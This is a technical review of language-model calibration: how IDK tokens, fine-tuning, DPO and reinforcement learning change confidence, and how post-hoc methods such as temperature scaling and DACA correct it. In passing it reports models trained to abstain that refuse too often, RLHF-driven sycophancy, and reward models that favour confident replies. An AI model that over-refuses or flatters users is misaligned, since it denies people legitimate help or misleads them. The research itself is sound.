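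Cohen and colleagues describe λ as larger when the model is more uncertain, but the formula mostly raises λ for confident mistakes. If the top choice has a probability of 0.9 and the correct token 0.01, λ is 0.49. If those probabilities are 0.02 and 0.01, λ is only 0.25. When a model spreads its probability evenly over 365 possible birthdays, λ is 0, and the penalty then lowers the probability of IDK even though the model has no information about which date is correct.

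Training became unstable in the two smallest models (70 and 160 million parameters) because the new token's initial probability was so small that the computer rounded it to zero. The token was also likely to appear often in longer texts, so the researchers set the decoder to ignore it when they tested summarization.

In a follow-up, *Pretrained LLMs Learn Multiple Types of Uncertainty*, Cohen, Fahn and de Melo (2025) trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of several models to predict whether their answers would be right. The classifiers often did better than chance on base models, but a classifier trained on one question set often failed on another. A base model may therefore have no single internal signal of confidence that it could express in words.

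The follow-up also reports that IDK training improved these predictions, but its table of results for the best layer of each model doesn't support this. Predictions for the IDK version of Mistral-7B were more accurate than those for the original on 7 of 16 question sets and less accurate on 9, and their average accuracy was 67%, compared with 69% for the original.

Later work has mostly applied the idea during fine-tuning, where it still reduces the number of correct answers. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (2026) found that removing a similar token from the training replies raised accuracy in both models tested. *Purging the Gray Zone* (2026) warns that models trained to abstain can refuse too often or still give false answers.

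### Writing doubt into the whole corpus

Developers can also write expressions of doubt into the pretraining text. For *It's All Training* (2026), the AI company PleIAs and its collaborators generated almost 80 billion tokens of text from 58,698 Wikipedia articles and trained models only on that text. In the part that teaches facts, 20% of the examples call for a refusal, a correction or a hedge. The reasoning before each answer uses special symbols to mark claims as certain or uncertain.

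To test the symbols, the researchers asked each model what it knew about 500 subjects from the training articles. They split the replies into separate facts and checked these against Wikipedia. The table gives the share of facts that Wikipedia supported, depending on which symbols were more common in the reasoning:

| Parameters | Mostly "certain" | Mostly "uncertain" |
|---|---|---|
| 56 million | 0.17 | 0.17 |
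| 350 million | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| 600 million | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| 13 billion (1 billion active at a time) | 0.50 | 0.41 |

In the three larger models, the symbols only weakly indicate accuracy. Even when the largest model's reasoning was mostly "certain", Wikipedia supported only half of its facts. This is unsurprising, because the symbols in the training text came from a helper model that had access to the source article. They record that model's certainty, much as forum posts record their writers' certainty.

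Abstention gave a clearer result. The largest model declined to describe 67% of subjects outside its training articles, compared with 20% of those inside. A web-trained model with the same number of active parameters declined only 7% of the outside subjects, but its training data probably covered many of them, and 81% of its checkable claims were correct. *It's All Training* partly attributes its models' abstention to the hedged examples. Its ablations replaced the whole corpus or removed all the reasoning, so the effect of the hedged examples alone is unknown.

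## What instruction tuning and reinforcement learning do to calibration

*Instruction tuning* trains a base model to follow requests, usually through SFT followed by DPO or reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report (2023) compared the model's calibration before and after this kind of training, and later papers often start from its result. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite it as evidence that instruction tuning and RLHF hurt calibration even when they improve accuracy.

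Newer open models follow the same pattern. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, gave six models multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which covers 57 subjects, and read off the probability of each answer letter. They tested the instruction-tuned versions both with and without the chat format, the markers that separate a user's messages from the model's replies. The table gives the ECE:

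| Model | Base | Instruction-tuned, no chat format | Instruction-tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

Average ECE rose from 0.06 to 0.22, while accuracy rose by about 5 percentage points. Most of the increase in ECE came from the training and only a little from the chat format. These ECE figures cover the probabilities of all four options, so they are not directly comparable with an ECE for the chosen answer alone. The calibration of stated confidence also got worse. When the models gave their confidence as a percentage, average ECE was 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the instruction-tuned ones in the chat format.

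Comparing finished models cannot show which stage of training changed their calibration. The stages minimize different losses, and only supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the next-token loss that tends to calibrate base models.

### Why rewarding right answers favors certainty

The earlier example with two answers, right 60% and 40% of the time, extends to any number of answers. Let $p_k$ be the probability that answer $k$ is right, given everything the model can tell from the question, and $q_k$ the probability that the model gives it. If each right answer earns a reward of 1, the expected reward is

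$$R = \sum_k p_k q_k \le \max_k p_k$$

$R$ is a weighted average of the $p_k$, so it cannot exceed the largest $p_k$. It reaches that value only when the model puts all its probability on the most likely answer, or divides it among answers tied for most likely. The next-token loss, $-\sum_k p_k \log q_k$, is instead lowest when $q_k = p_k$ for every answer.

The two objectives also differ in where they push a model that is already calibrated. A network computes its probabilities from a score $z_k$ for each answer, with $q_k$ proportional to $e^{z_k}$. A small training step changes each score in proportion to

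$$p_k - q_k \ \text{ (next-token loss)} \qquad \text{or} \qquad q_k\,(p_k - R) \ \text{ (reward)}$$

In the two-answer example, a calibrated model has $q = (0.6, 0.4)$, and training on the next-token loss keeps it there. Its expected reward is 0.52, so reward training raises A's score by an amount proportional to 0.6 × 0.08 = 0.048 and lowers B's by the same amount. Reward training keeps shifting probability from B to A until A has all of it.

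Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best distribution is proportional to $q_k^{\text{start}} e^{p_k/\beta}$. In the example, A's probability rises only to 92% when $\beta = 0.1$. At $\beta = 0.001$, a setting used in one of the experiments below, the penalty barely changes the optimum.

DPO has no explicit reward, but it leads to a similar result. Its loss for a preferred reply $y_w$ and a rejected reply $y_l$ is

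$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{r(y_w)}{r(y_l)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the S-shaped logistic function and $r(y)$ is the reply's current probability divided by its probability before DPO. This is a proper loss for predicting which reply wins a comparison, which is different from predicting which answer is right. If A wins 60% of its comparisons with B, the loss is lowest when $r(A)/r(B) = 1.5^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.05$, that multiplies the odds of A over B by about 3,300.

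These are the end points of unlimited training, and real runs stop earlier. The argument also applies only to confidence measured from token probabilities or sampled answers, because rewarding right answers does not directly train what a model says about its confidence. Certainty does no harm on questions where the model can identify the right answer.

### Comparing the objectives on one model

In the Mistral-7B comparison by Nakkiran and colleagues, only the DPO model was clearly miscalibrated, as the difference in losses would suggest. However, the data changed as well as the objective, because DPO trained on pairs of replies that the SFT stage had not used. In their wider set of tests, post-trained models were mostly overconfident, but several were underconfident when they reasoned step by step on grade-school mathematics.

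Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, trained separate copies of Qwen3-4B-Instruct for 1,600 steps with SFT, DPO or GRPO (group relative policy optimization), using the same examples from seven benchmarks for each method. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that samples several replies to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. On classification and multiple-choice tasks, confidence was the probability of the chosen label, rescaled so that the probabilities of the valid labels summed to 1. On mathematics and trivia, the model answered and then judged whether its answer was correct, and confidence was the probability of "Yes" divided by the combined probability of "Yes" and "No".

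| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 78.2% | 0.806 | 0.163 |
| SFT | 82.0% | 0.879 | 0.034 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.809 | 0.135 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.785 | 0.117 |

SFT clearly improved calibration the most. Xie and colleagues say in their summary that GRPO and DPO made confidence less reliable, but both methods lowered ECE, and only DPO lowered AUROC. They attribute the lower ECE to higher accuracy. That is plausible for the multiple-choice tasks, where average confidence was close to 1 and ECE was therefore about equal to the share of wrong answers. But it can't explain the result on trivia without supporting documents, where GRPO lowered ECE from 0.255 to 0.191 and left accuracy almost unchanged, at 54.2% before and 54.4% after.

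The derivation above offers a better explanation. If an answer is right with probability $p$ and the model says "Yes" with probability $q$, the expected reward for a correct verdict is $pq + (1-p)(1-q)$. The best policy is a certain "Yes" when $p$ is above one half and a certain "No" when it is below. Xie and colleagues sorted the trivia answers by confidence into ten equal groups, five of which appear here:

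| Group, from least confident | Starting model: confidence, accuracy | SFT: confidence, accuracy | GRPO: confidence, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00, 17% | 0.12, 5% | 0.00, 14% |
| 4 | 0.98, 34% | 0.31, 23% | 0.00, 30% |
| 5 | 1.00, 45% | 0.46, 44% | 0.01, 44% |
| 6 | 1.00, 59% | 0.64, 64% | 0.96, 67% |
| 8 | 1.00, 82% | 0.86, 91% | 1.00, 89% |

After GRPO, the model's confidence jumped from almost 0 for a group of answers with 44% accuracy to almost 1 for a group with 67%. The starting model made the same kind of jump too early, among answers that were right only about a third of the time. GRPO therefore moved the threshold to the right place, but the model still didn't express intermediate levels of confidence. It was overconfident above the threshold and underconfident below it.

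Confidence this extreme can still rank answers. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the starting model's average confidence rounded to 1.000 in nine of the ten groups, yet accuracy rose from 65% to almost 100% across those groups. The confidence scores still differed in later decimal places, which is why AUROC can stay respectable while ECE is poor. But thresholds become hard to use. In a system that looked up documents whenever confidence fell below a threshold, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered a lookup from 25% to only 31% for the starting model, compared with 2% to 84% for the SFT model.

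It is less certain how far the SFT result generalizes. The training examples included the model's own answers, labelled right or wrong, so SFT minimized a proper loss on the same judgment that the test measured. The training and test questions also came from the same benchmarks. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, so the experiment shows that SFT with correctness labels can repair calibration, but it is weaker evidence that ordinary SFT preserves it. The experiment was also an odd test of DPO, because the rejected reply to mathematics and trivia questions was an empty string.

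### Confidence at different points in a chain of reasoning

Reinforcement learning can damage calibration and still improve discrimination, at least once a model has finished reasoning. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2026) compares three copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on the same mathematics problems. The SFT copy learned from a larger model's correct solutions. The reinforcement learning copy used GRPO with a reward for correct final answers. The third used *on-policy distillation*, in which the model writes its own solution and learns to match the larger model's probabilities at each token.

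Their confidence score measures how sharply the model concentrates its probability when it chooses a token:

$$c = -\frac{1}{k} \sum_{v \,\in\, \text{top } k} \log P(v)$$

The sum covers the $k$ most likely tokens. When one token dominates, the others have tiny probabilities and $c$ is large. Because $c$ has no upper limit, it cannot match a percentage of right answers. The paper uses "calibration" for what this report calls discrimination.

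Li and colleagues measured confidence just before the reasoning began and tested whether it predicted which problems the model would solve. They also sampled many complete solutions and compared an ordinary majority vote with a vote among the most confident 10%. The figures are averages over four sets of competition and textbook problems:

| Training | AUROC before reasoning | Accuracy, majority vote | Accuracy, vote among most confident 10% |
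|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| SFT | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |
| On-policy distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |

After reinforcement learning, the model's initial confidence tended to be higher on problems it would fail. Using confidence over the whole solution, however, beat the majority vote by 5.4 points. Right and wrong solutions had nearly the same confidence at first and separated once the model had settled on an approach. After on-policy distillation, by contrast, confidence was informative early in a solution, but by the later part the model was more confident in wrong attempts than in right ones.

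Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) improved accuracy more than reinforcement learning did when Li and colleagues stopped solutions partway through because confidence in them had fallen below a threshold. The SFT model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a difficult high-school math competition, rose from 18.8% to 26.9% with only 30% of the original tokens. The reinforcement learning model's accuracy rose from 21.6% to 22.9%.

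The ranking of the three methods may not hold for other models or test sets. All the models were trained from the same 7-billion-parameter model, and two of the four test sets are AIME exams with only 30 problems each. About half of the 5.4-point gain comes from the 2025 exam, where the average difference was about three problems. The result does fit the derivation, though, because a reward for the final answer doesn't depend on whether the model knows in advance that a problem is solvable, so nothing in the training preserves that information.

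### When supervised fine-tuning makes confidence worse

SFT still uses a proper loss, but that is not enough to keep a model calibrated. *Confident in a Confidence Score* compared 216 combinations of confidence score, dataset and model before and after SFT. After SFT, confidence was better at ranking answers by quality in 104 combinations (47 statistically significant) and worse in 112 (43 statistically significant).

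The near-even split is partly an artifact, because the study does not reverse scores that rise when a model is less certain, such as the entropy of its token predictions. For the BART model on translation, the ranking measure rose by 0.209 when confidence was average token probability and fell by 0.208 when it was token entropy, so the same change in the model counts as both an improvement and a decline.

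On its own, average token probability ranked answers better after SFT in 13 of the 18 model-dataset pairs, and four of the five declines were on grade-school mathematics. Some models were not really attempting the task before SFT, so the pre-SFT results are a poor baseline. 110 combinations got worse relative to the end of the first pass through the training data, but only two significantly.

The study is more useful on how confidence changes during SFT. In all 18 pairings, token probability rose from one pass to the next for more than half of the test answers, including many that had not improved. On two datasets, confidence was slightly higher for questions that resembled the training examples. Fine-tuning can therefore make a model more confident because a question looks familiar, whether or not it knows the answer.

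*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can significantly degrade calibration. Based on earlier work, the paper suggests that fine-tuning makes the model's internal representations of different prompts less varied. Label smoothing reduced expected calibration error (ECE) for every combination of model and SFT dataset tested, with little loss of accuracy. This technique moves a small part of the training target from the correct token to all the others, so complete certainty no longer gives the lowest loss.

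A proper loss calibrates a model when the questions are familiar and the model doesn't overfit, which helps to explain why SFT is less safe for calibration than pretraining. SFT datasets are small, developers often train on them several times, and the replies come from people or models that may know things the trained model doesn't. A model that learns to give a definite answer to every question in such a dataset may do the same when it has to guess. The experiment by Xie and colleagues avoided much of this problem by using the model's own solutions and testing on the same kinds of questions.

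### Reward models that prefer confident replies

Rewarding right answers explains why token probabilities become extreme, but the reward model used in RLHF may also directly favor high stated confidence. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* with pairs of replies from RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models. They made two copies of a reply and added a random confidence score from 7 to 10 to one and from 0 to 3 to the other. The reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy higher, whether the reply was the better or the worse of its pair.

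The bias interfered with judgments of quality. When the better reply had a low confidence score and the worse reply had a high one, the reward models ranked the worse reply higher much more often than they did without the scores. Datasets for training reward models rarely contain numerical confidence scores, so the models probably did not learn the bias from such examples. It may come from the more general preference for unhedged replies that Zhou and colleagues found in preference data.

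Leng and colleagues then tested whether models trained on these rewards acquire the bias. On commonsense questions, two models trained with RLHF or DPO stated high confidence more often than their SFT-only versions did. But higher confidence causes miscalibration only if accuracy doesn't rise with it. The paper reports that ordinary training with PPO (proximal policy optimization, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF) made calibration worse than SFT alone, but its results for Llama3-8B mostly show the opposite, with a lower ECE in 9 of 12 tests. For Mistral-7B, the changes were small and went in both directions.

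A second version of the experiment tests the mechanism better because a quarter of its single-turn prompts requested a confidence score. The prompts in ordinary PPO never did, so the reward model had no confidence scores to reward. After the second version of training, Llama3-8B had a higher ECE than the SFT model in 9 of the 12 tests, and accuracy had risen in the other three. On science questions answered directly, AUROC fell from 0.61 to 0.50, which is chance level.

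The bias is most harmful when developers train a model to state its confidence and grade it with an ordinary reward model. Leng and colleagues also tried rewards that account for answer quality, which is one of several ways to train stated confidence directly.

### More confidence in an answer presented as the model's own

The chat format has its own effect on confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed their six instruction-tuned models a question with one of its four options as the answer, and asked how likely it was to be correct. Sometimes the answer appeared in the model's own earlier reply, and sometimes in the user's message. Average confidence was higher for the model's "own" answer with all three ways of asking:

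| How the researchers measured confidence | Extra confidence, in percentage points | Increase in ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "true" | 15.8 | 0.098 |
| Stated percentage | 18.1 | 0.179 |
| Phrase from "very low" to "very high" | 26.8 | 0.261 |

The paper's headline figure of "up to 26%" corresponds to the last row, an average over six models that varied widely. With the verbal scale, the difference was 46 points for Qwen3 30B and less than 3 for Llama 3.1 70B. GPT-5.2 gave 8 to 22 points more confidence to its own answers, depending on how the researchers asked. On mathematics, common misconceptions and questions without answer options, the average difference was between 8 and 20 points.

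The researchers inserted each of the four options in turn, so the models had not chosen most of these answers. An answer's position in the conversation was enough to raise the model's confidence in it. Because only one option can be right, confidence in the four should add up to 100%. The total was between 198% and 315% when the answers appeared as the model's own, and between 135% and 243% when they came from the user.

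Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that a model treats an answer in its own reply as evidence that it had good reason to give that answer. This inference would be sensible if the model had really chosen the answer. The wording could also explain part of the difference, since the request for a percentage mentioned "your answer" in one condition and "the answer" in the other. The test doesn't show which stage of training causes the effect, because base models have no separate role for the assistant and the researchers compared only finished models.

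The effect seems to conflict with *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with users, which RLHF can increase. But the two may be compatible, because the user in this test only supplied an answer and did not argue for it. Developers can lower ECE without further training by moving a model's answer into a user message before asking the model how confident it is. The model remains overconfident, however, as the totals over 100% show.

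## Correcting confidence after training is finished

Instruction-tuned models are usually overconfident, but a developer can correct their confidence scores without retraining the models. Two common methods are temperature scaling, which has only one adjustable number, and Platt scaling, which has two.

### Temperature scaling and Platt scaling

Temperature scaling divides the model's score for each possible answer, called a *logit*, by the same positive number $\tau$ before turning the scores into probabilities:

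$$p_k(\tau) = \frac{e^{z_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

where $z_k$ is the logit of answer $k$. If two answers have logits 2 and 0, the confidence in the first is $e^2/(e^2+1)$, or 0.88. At $\tau = 2$ the logits become 1 and 0, and the confidence falls to 0.73. A temperature below 1 raises confidence instead, and a very high one brings both answers close to 0.5. (Chatbots have a setting of the same name that uses this formula to make replies more or less varied. Here it changes only the confidence score and leaves the reply alone.)

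To fit the temperature $\tau$, a developer collects questions with known answers and finds the value that minimizes the pretraining penalty, −log *p*, on the right answers. If the two possible answers had logits of 2 and 0 on every question, and the answer with the higher logit were right 73% of the time, the best temperature would be 2.

In practice the gap between the logits varies, and one temperature may not suit every question. Suppose that half of the questions have logits of 2 and 0 and the other half have 4 and 0:

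| Logits | Accuracy | Raw confidence | Temperature scaling | Platt scaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 60% | 0.88 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 4 and 0 | 90% | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.90 |

The best single temperature is about 2.3. It lowers the ECE from 0.18 to 0.08, but the model is still overconfident on the first kind of question and is now underconfident on the second. Platt scaling has a second number, which removes the remaining error in this case:

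$$c' = \sigma\!\left(a \ln \frac{c}{1-c} + b\right)$$

Here $c$ is the raw confidence, $c'$ the corrected one and $\sigma$ the logistic function. The developer fits $a$ and $b$ by minimizing the same kind of penalty, applied to whether each answer was right. In the example, $a$ is 0.90 and $b$ is −1.39. With two possible answers, temperature scaling is the special case in which $b = 0$ and $a = 1/\tau$. Platt scaling needs only one confidence figure per answer, so it also works on stated confidence.

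*Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more flexible correction that gives each answer option its own temperature and its own shift up or down. This can correct a model that favors the letter A whatever the question, and unlike a single temperature, it can change which answer ranks highest. Jin and colleagues also warn that a temperature fitted on one dataset often doesn't suit another. One possible reason is that the best temperature depends on the mix of questions. For those in the table above, it would be 4.9 for the first kind alone and 1.8 for the second.

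### What rescaling cannot fix

Applying an increasing function to a single confidence score, as Platt scaling does when $a$ is positive, cannot improve AUROC. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, published in November 2026, examined the practical effect of this limit in seven models on AfriMMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions professionally translated into 16 African languages. It measured the share of questions each model could answer, starting with those it was most confident about, without exceeding its error rate in English.

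Platt scaling, fitted separately for each model and language, lowered average ECE from 0.43 to about 0.05, but the share of questions the models could answer stayed at 7.5%. Their token-probability confidence separated right answers from wrong ones poorly in the African languages, with an AUROC of 0.60 compared with 0.82 in English. If the confidence scores had ranked the same answers perfectly, the models could have answered 51% of the questions. They still could not have answered the other 49%, because too many of their answers were wrong.

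The results for stated confidence were even more lopsided. Platt scaling reduced its ECE to 0.04, but its AUROC stayed near chance. The corrected confidence was therefore accurate on average but little help in deciding which answers to pass to a person.

Temperature scaling can slightly change how questions rank by confidence when there are more than two options, because the corrected confidence also depends on the logits of the other options. Suppose one question has logits of 2, 0, 0 and 0, and another has 0.8 and 0 with the other two options ruled out. The model's confidence is 0.71 on the first and 0.69 on the second. At a temperature of 2, these become 0.48 and 0.60, so the order reverses. But adjusting a single temperature can do little to improve the ranking across a set of questions.

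### Using the base model instead of an answer key

Fitting either function normally requires questions with known answers. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, avoid this by using the base model, which is often well calibrated, as a reference. Their method, DACA (disagreement-aware confidence alignment), looks for the temperature that brings the post-trained model's probabilities as close as possible to the base model's. The distance between the two is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

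$$\text{KL} = \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k(\tau)}$$

where $p_k$ is the base model's probability for option $k$ and $q_k(\tau)$ is the post-trained model's probability after scaling. Minimizing it is the same as ordinary temperature scaling, except that the base model's probabilities take the place of the right answer.

The fit goes wrong when the two models choose different answers. Suppose every question has two options, the post-trained model's logits are always 2 and 0, and the base model's confidence is always 0.74. The models agree on 80% of the questions, and 80% of their shared answers are right. On the 20% of questions where they disagree, each model is right half the time. Both models therefore have an accuracy of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 74%, so the ideal correction would lower the post-trained model's confidence from 0.88 to 0.74.

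The base model gives the post-trained model's answer a probability of 0.74 where the two models agree and only 0.26 where they disagree. Fitting to all questions yields the average, 0.64, so the corrected model is underconfident by 10 percentage points. The base model's confidence was accurate for its own answer but was the wrong target for a different one. Luo and colleagues add that post-training usually makes a model more accurate, and when it does, the base model's confidence is too low for that reason as well.

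A disagreement can even leave the fit without a best temperature. With two options, no temperature can lower the chosen answer's probability below 0.5, so if the target is 0.26, $\tau$ grows without limit. Luo and colleagues state that this happens with any number of options $K$ whenever the base model gives the chosen answer a probability below $1/K$. That is too general. Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *SupportCal*, a paper by a different team, prove that a finite best temperature exists if and only if

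$$\sum_k p_k z_k > \frac{1}{K}\sum_k z_k$$

on average over the questions, where $z_k$ are the post-trained model's logits. Take a question with logits of 3, 2, 0 and 0 to which the base model gives probabilities of 0.2, 0.7, 0.05 and 0.05. The left side is 2.0 and the right side 1.25, so the best temperature is finite even though the base model gives the chosen answer less than 1/4.

DACA simply leaves the disagreements out. In the example, it fits $\tau$ to the 80% of questions on which the models agree, which gives exactly 0.74. Luo and colleagues tested it on the 57 subjects of MMLU, with a separate temperature for each subject, and found these average ECEs:

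| Model | Uncorrected | DACA | Temperature scaling with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.164 | 0.084 | 0.087 |
| Gemma-3-12B-Instruct | 0.237 | 0.086 | 0.097 |
| Yi-1.5-34B-Chat | 0.162 | 0.095 | 0.086 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 0.129 | 0.078 | 0.084 |

DACA did about as well as temperature scaling with labels. The comparison may favor DACA, because each subject had only a small validation set, and fitting the temperature to a few right and wrong answers is noisier than fitting it to the base model's probabilities. DACA also worked after each stage of post-training. On MedMCQA, a set of medical entrance exam questions, it lowered the ECE of a version of Llama-3.1-8B from 0.149 to 0.046 after SFT, and from 0.251 to 0.054 after SFT and DPO.

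Luo and colleagues also report that DACA raises accuracy among the answers above any fixed confidence threshold. This is mostly because DACA lowers confidence, so fewer answers pass the threshold. It helps a developer who has to choose a threshold in advance, but it doesn't mean that DACA ranks answers better.

### Learning from the disagreements

Leaving out the questions on which a post-trained model and its base model disagree can discard a large part of the data. In *SupportCal*'s tests, the median share of such questions was 28.9% on MedMCQA and 46.7% on MathQA, a set of mathematics word problems.

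DACA also applies a temperature fitted on other examples to the disagreements. In the example above, every answer ends up with a confidence of 0.74 and the ECE is 0. But the model is right on 80% of the agreements and 50% of the disagreements, so it is underconfident on the agreements and overconfident on the disagreements, and the two errors cancel. *DiCal* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a successor to DACA, introduces a version of ECE that detects this cancellation and fits a separate temperature to each group.

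For the disagreements, DiCal needs a target that doesn't depend on labels. It treats the two models' answers as candidates and splits the chance that the post-trained model is right into two factors:

$$P(\text{right}) = P(\text{a candidate is right}) \times P(\text{its answer is right} \mid \text{a candidate is right})$$

When the base and post-trained models disagree on an answer, DiCal multiplies two factors to get a target confidence. The first is the total probability the base model gives the two candidate answers. The second is how strongly the later layers favor one candidate over the other, since the two models' predictions separate sharply after a certain layer. For example, if the base model gives the candidates 0.5 and 0.3, and the later layers favor the post-trained model's answer by 60 to 40, the target is 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. On MMLU, DiCal lowered the expected calibration error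 (ECE) of Qwen3.5-9B from 0.138 to 0.007 without changing any answers.

Unlike a single temperature, two temperatures can also raise AUROC. In the example, giving agreements a confidence of 0.8 and disagreements 0.5 raises AUROC from 0.50 to 0.62, because confidence now depends on whether the base model chose the same answer.

SupportCal keeps a single temperature but also uses the examples where the base and post-trained models disagree to set it, giving each one a weight. To compute the weight, it divides the base model's probability for the post-trained model's answer by the base model's probability for its own top answer, then multiplies the result by the average of the same ratio in other base models of similar size. The weight is therefore largest when several base models assign the post-trained model's answer nearly as much probability as their own top answers.

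Average ECE over 12 models on MedMCQA was 0.051 with SupportCal and 0.067 with DACA. About a third of that difference comes from one small model, Gemma3-4B. On MathQA, the averages over seven models were 0.057 with SupportCal and 0.078 with DACA.

In an experiment in the same paper, adding disagreements back at full weight lowered ECE until about half were included, then raised it. Since disagreements can affect the result only through the temperature, DACA's temperature must have been too low for these models on average, and using every disagreement made it too high. SupportCal's weights produce a temperature in between, which helps explain the gain. The weights may also identify the more informative disagreements, but lower ECE doesn't prove that they do.

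### Recovering calibration from pretraining

DACA's results depend on how well calibrated the reference model is. OpenAI has not released a base model for GPT-4o, so Luo and colleagues used three small base models from other developers as references. On MedMCQA, GPT-4o's ECE fell from 0.212 to 0.070 with Gemma-3-12B, 0.078 with Qwen2.5-7B and 0.080 with Llama-3-8B. The reference models' ECEs were in the same order, at 0.044, 0.070 and 0.095. Three models are too few to establish a trend, but this order is what one would expect if DACA copies its reference model's calibration.

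Tan and colleagues take the confidence from the base model instead of adjusting a temperature. They give it the question and the post-trained model's answer, and average the probabilities it assigns to the answer's tokens. The method needs no labels, works on free-form answers, and can change how answers rank by confidence. For Llama3.1-8B-Instruct, it cut ECE on TriviaQA from 0.173 to 0.031, close to the 0.023 of temperature scaling with labels. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, it cut ECE only from 0.453 to 0.246, while temperature scaling with labels reached 0.046.

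In the second version of their method, Tan and colleagues trained a single linear map to turn the post-trained model's final internal state into the base model's, then computed probabilities with the base model's output layer. Average ECE over three models and five question sets was 0.186, compared with 0.164 for the base model itself. This suggests that the post-trained model retains most of the information needed to reconstruct the base model's confidence, even though its own probabilities no longer reflect it.

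Another approach is to move the model's weights part of the way back. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, combine the weights from before and after instruction tuning:

$$\theta(\lambda) = (1 - \lambda)\,\theta_{\text{base}} + \lambda\,\theta_{\text{instruct}}$$

At $\lambda = 0$ this is the base model, and at $\lambda = 1$ the instruction-tuned one. Their main experiments followed an arc between the two sets of weights instead of this straight line, but both worked. The merging requires no training, and because it produces a new model, it can change the answers as well as the confidence. For Llama-3.1-8B, they report results on BBH (a collection of hard reasoning tasks) and GPQA (graduate-level science questions):

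| Test | Base: accuracy | Instruction-tuned: accuracy, ECE | Merged: accuracy, ECE | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH | 46.5% | 50.7%, 0.198 | 51.0%, 0.074 | 0.9 |
| GPQA | 31.5% | 29.1%, 0.320 | 33.0%, 0.065 | 0.7 |

Merging removed most of the calibration error without reducing accuracy. The accuracy gains over the better parent are small, and they look more reliable than they are because $\lambda$ differed between the two tests. Hu and colleagues find, though, that $\lambda = 0.5$ works well as a default. For the 12- and 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3 models on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the best merge was more than 4 percentage points more accurate than the instruction-tuned model. Part of that gain only restores accuracy lost during instruction tuning, since the 12-billion-parameter base model was already 2.6 points ahead.

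Merging also reversed some of the gains from instruction tuning. As $\lambda$ fell, the models followed instructions less reliably and produced more toxic text. Hu and colleagues measured ECE but not AUROC, so their results don't show whether merging improves how well a model's confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones.

DACA and weight interpolation happen after training, but the calibration they restore comes from pretraining. If the base model had learned from its pretraining text to be 80% confident in a popular misconception, DACA would treat that confidence as correct. A developer who uses these corrections still needs a well-calibrated base model, so the choice Fan and colleagues pose between better pretraining data and later correction is partly a false one. Temperature scaling and Platt scaling with labels don't have this dependence, because they adjust the model's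 confidence to match how often it is right on labeled questions.

### Agreement between two answers

Base models are a poor reference for calibrating models that reason at length. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) gave the output of five Qwen3 reasoning models to their base models. The base models' confidence in the whole response had an AUROC between 0.34 and 0.43, so they tended to be more confident in responses that led to wrong answers. Their confidence in the final answer alone was close to chance. Zollo and colleagues suggest that long chains of reasoning are too unlike what the base models learned. They tested the base models' raw probabilities, not DACA's temperature fit, so the result counts most directly against the method of Tan and colleagues, who had not tried it on complex reasoning.

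Zollo and colleagues' own method, BASC, uses agreement between a model's answers instead. Sampled-answer confidence normally takes dozens of replies to each question. BASC draws only two during calibration and records whether they match. One match says little about one question, but the average over many questions is informative. If $U$ is any confidence score for the first reply, $B$ is 1 when the second reply matches it and 0 otherwise, and $S$ is the probability of a match, then

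$$\mathbb{E}[B \mid U] = \mathbb{E}[S \mid U]$$

Among all the questions with a token-probability confidence near 0.9, the share of matching pairs therefore estimates the average sampled-answer confidence.

BASC turns these pairs into a calibrator with *isotonic regression*, which fits a step function that never goes down. Suppose five questions, ordered from lowest to highest token probability, score 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, where 1 is a match and 0 is no match. The second score is higher than the third, so the procedure replaces both with their average, and the fitted values are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1. Once the function is fitted, the model needs to answer each new question only once.

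A second version first trains a simple classifier to predict matches from the model's internal state, which can improve the ranking. Zollo and colleagues tested both on 36 pairings of reasoning models with mathematics, science and trivia questions:

| Confidence score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.197 | 0.655 |
| BASC on token probability | 0.069 | 0.647 |
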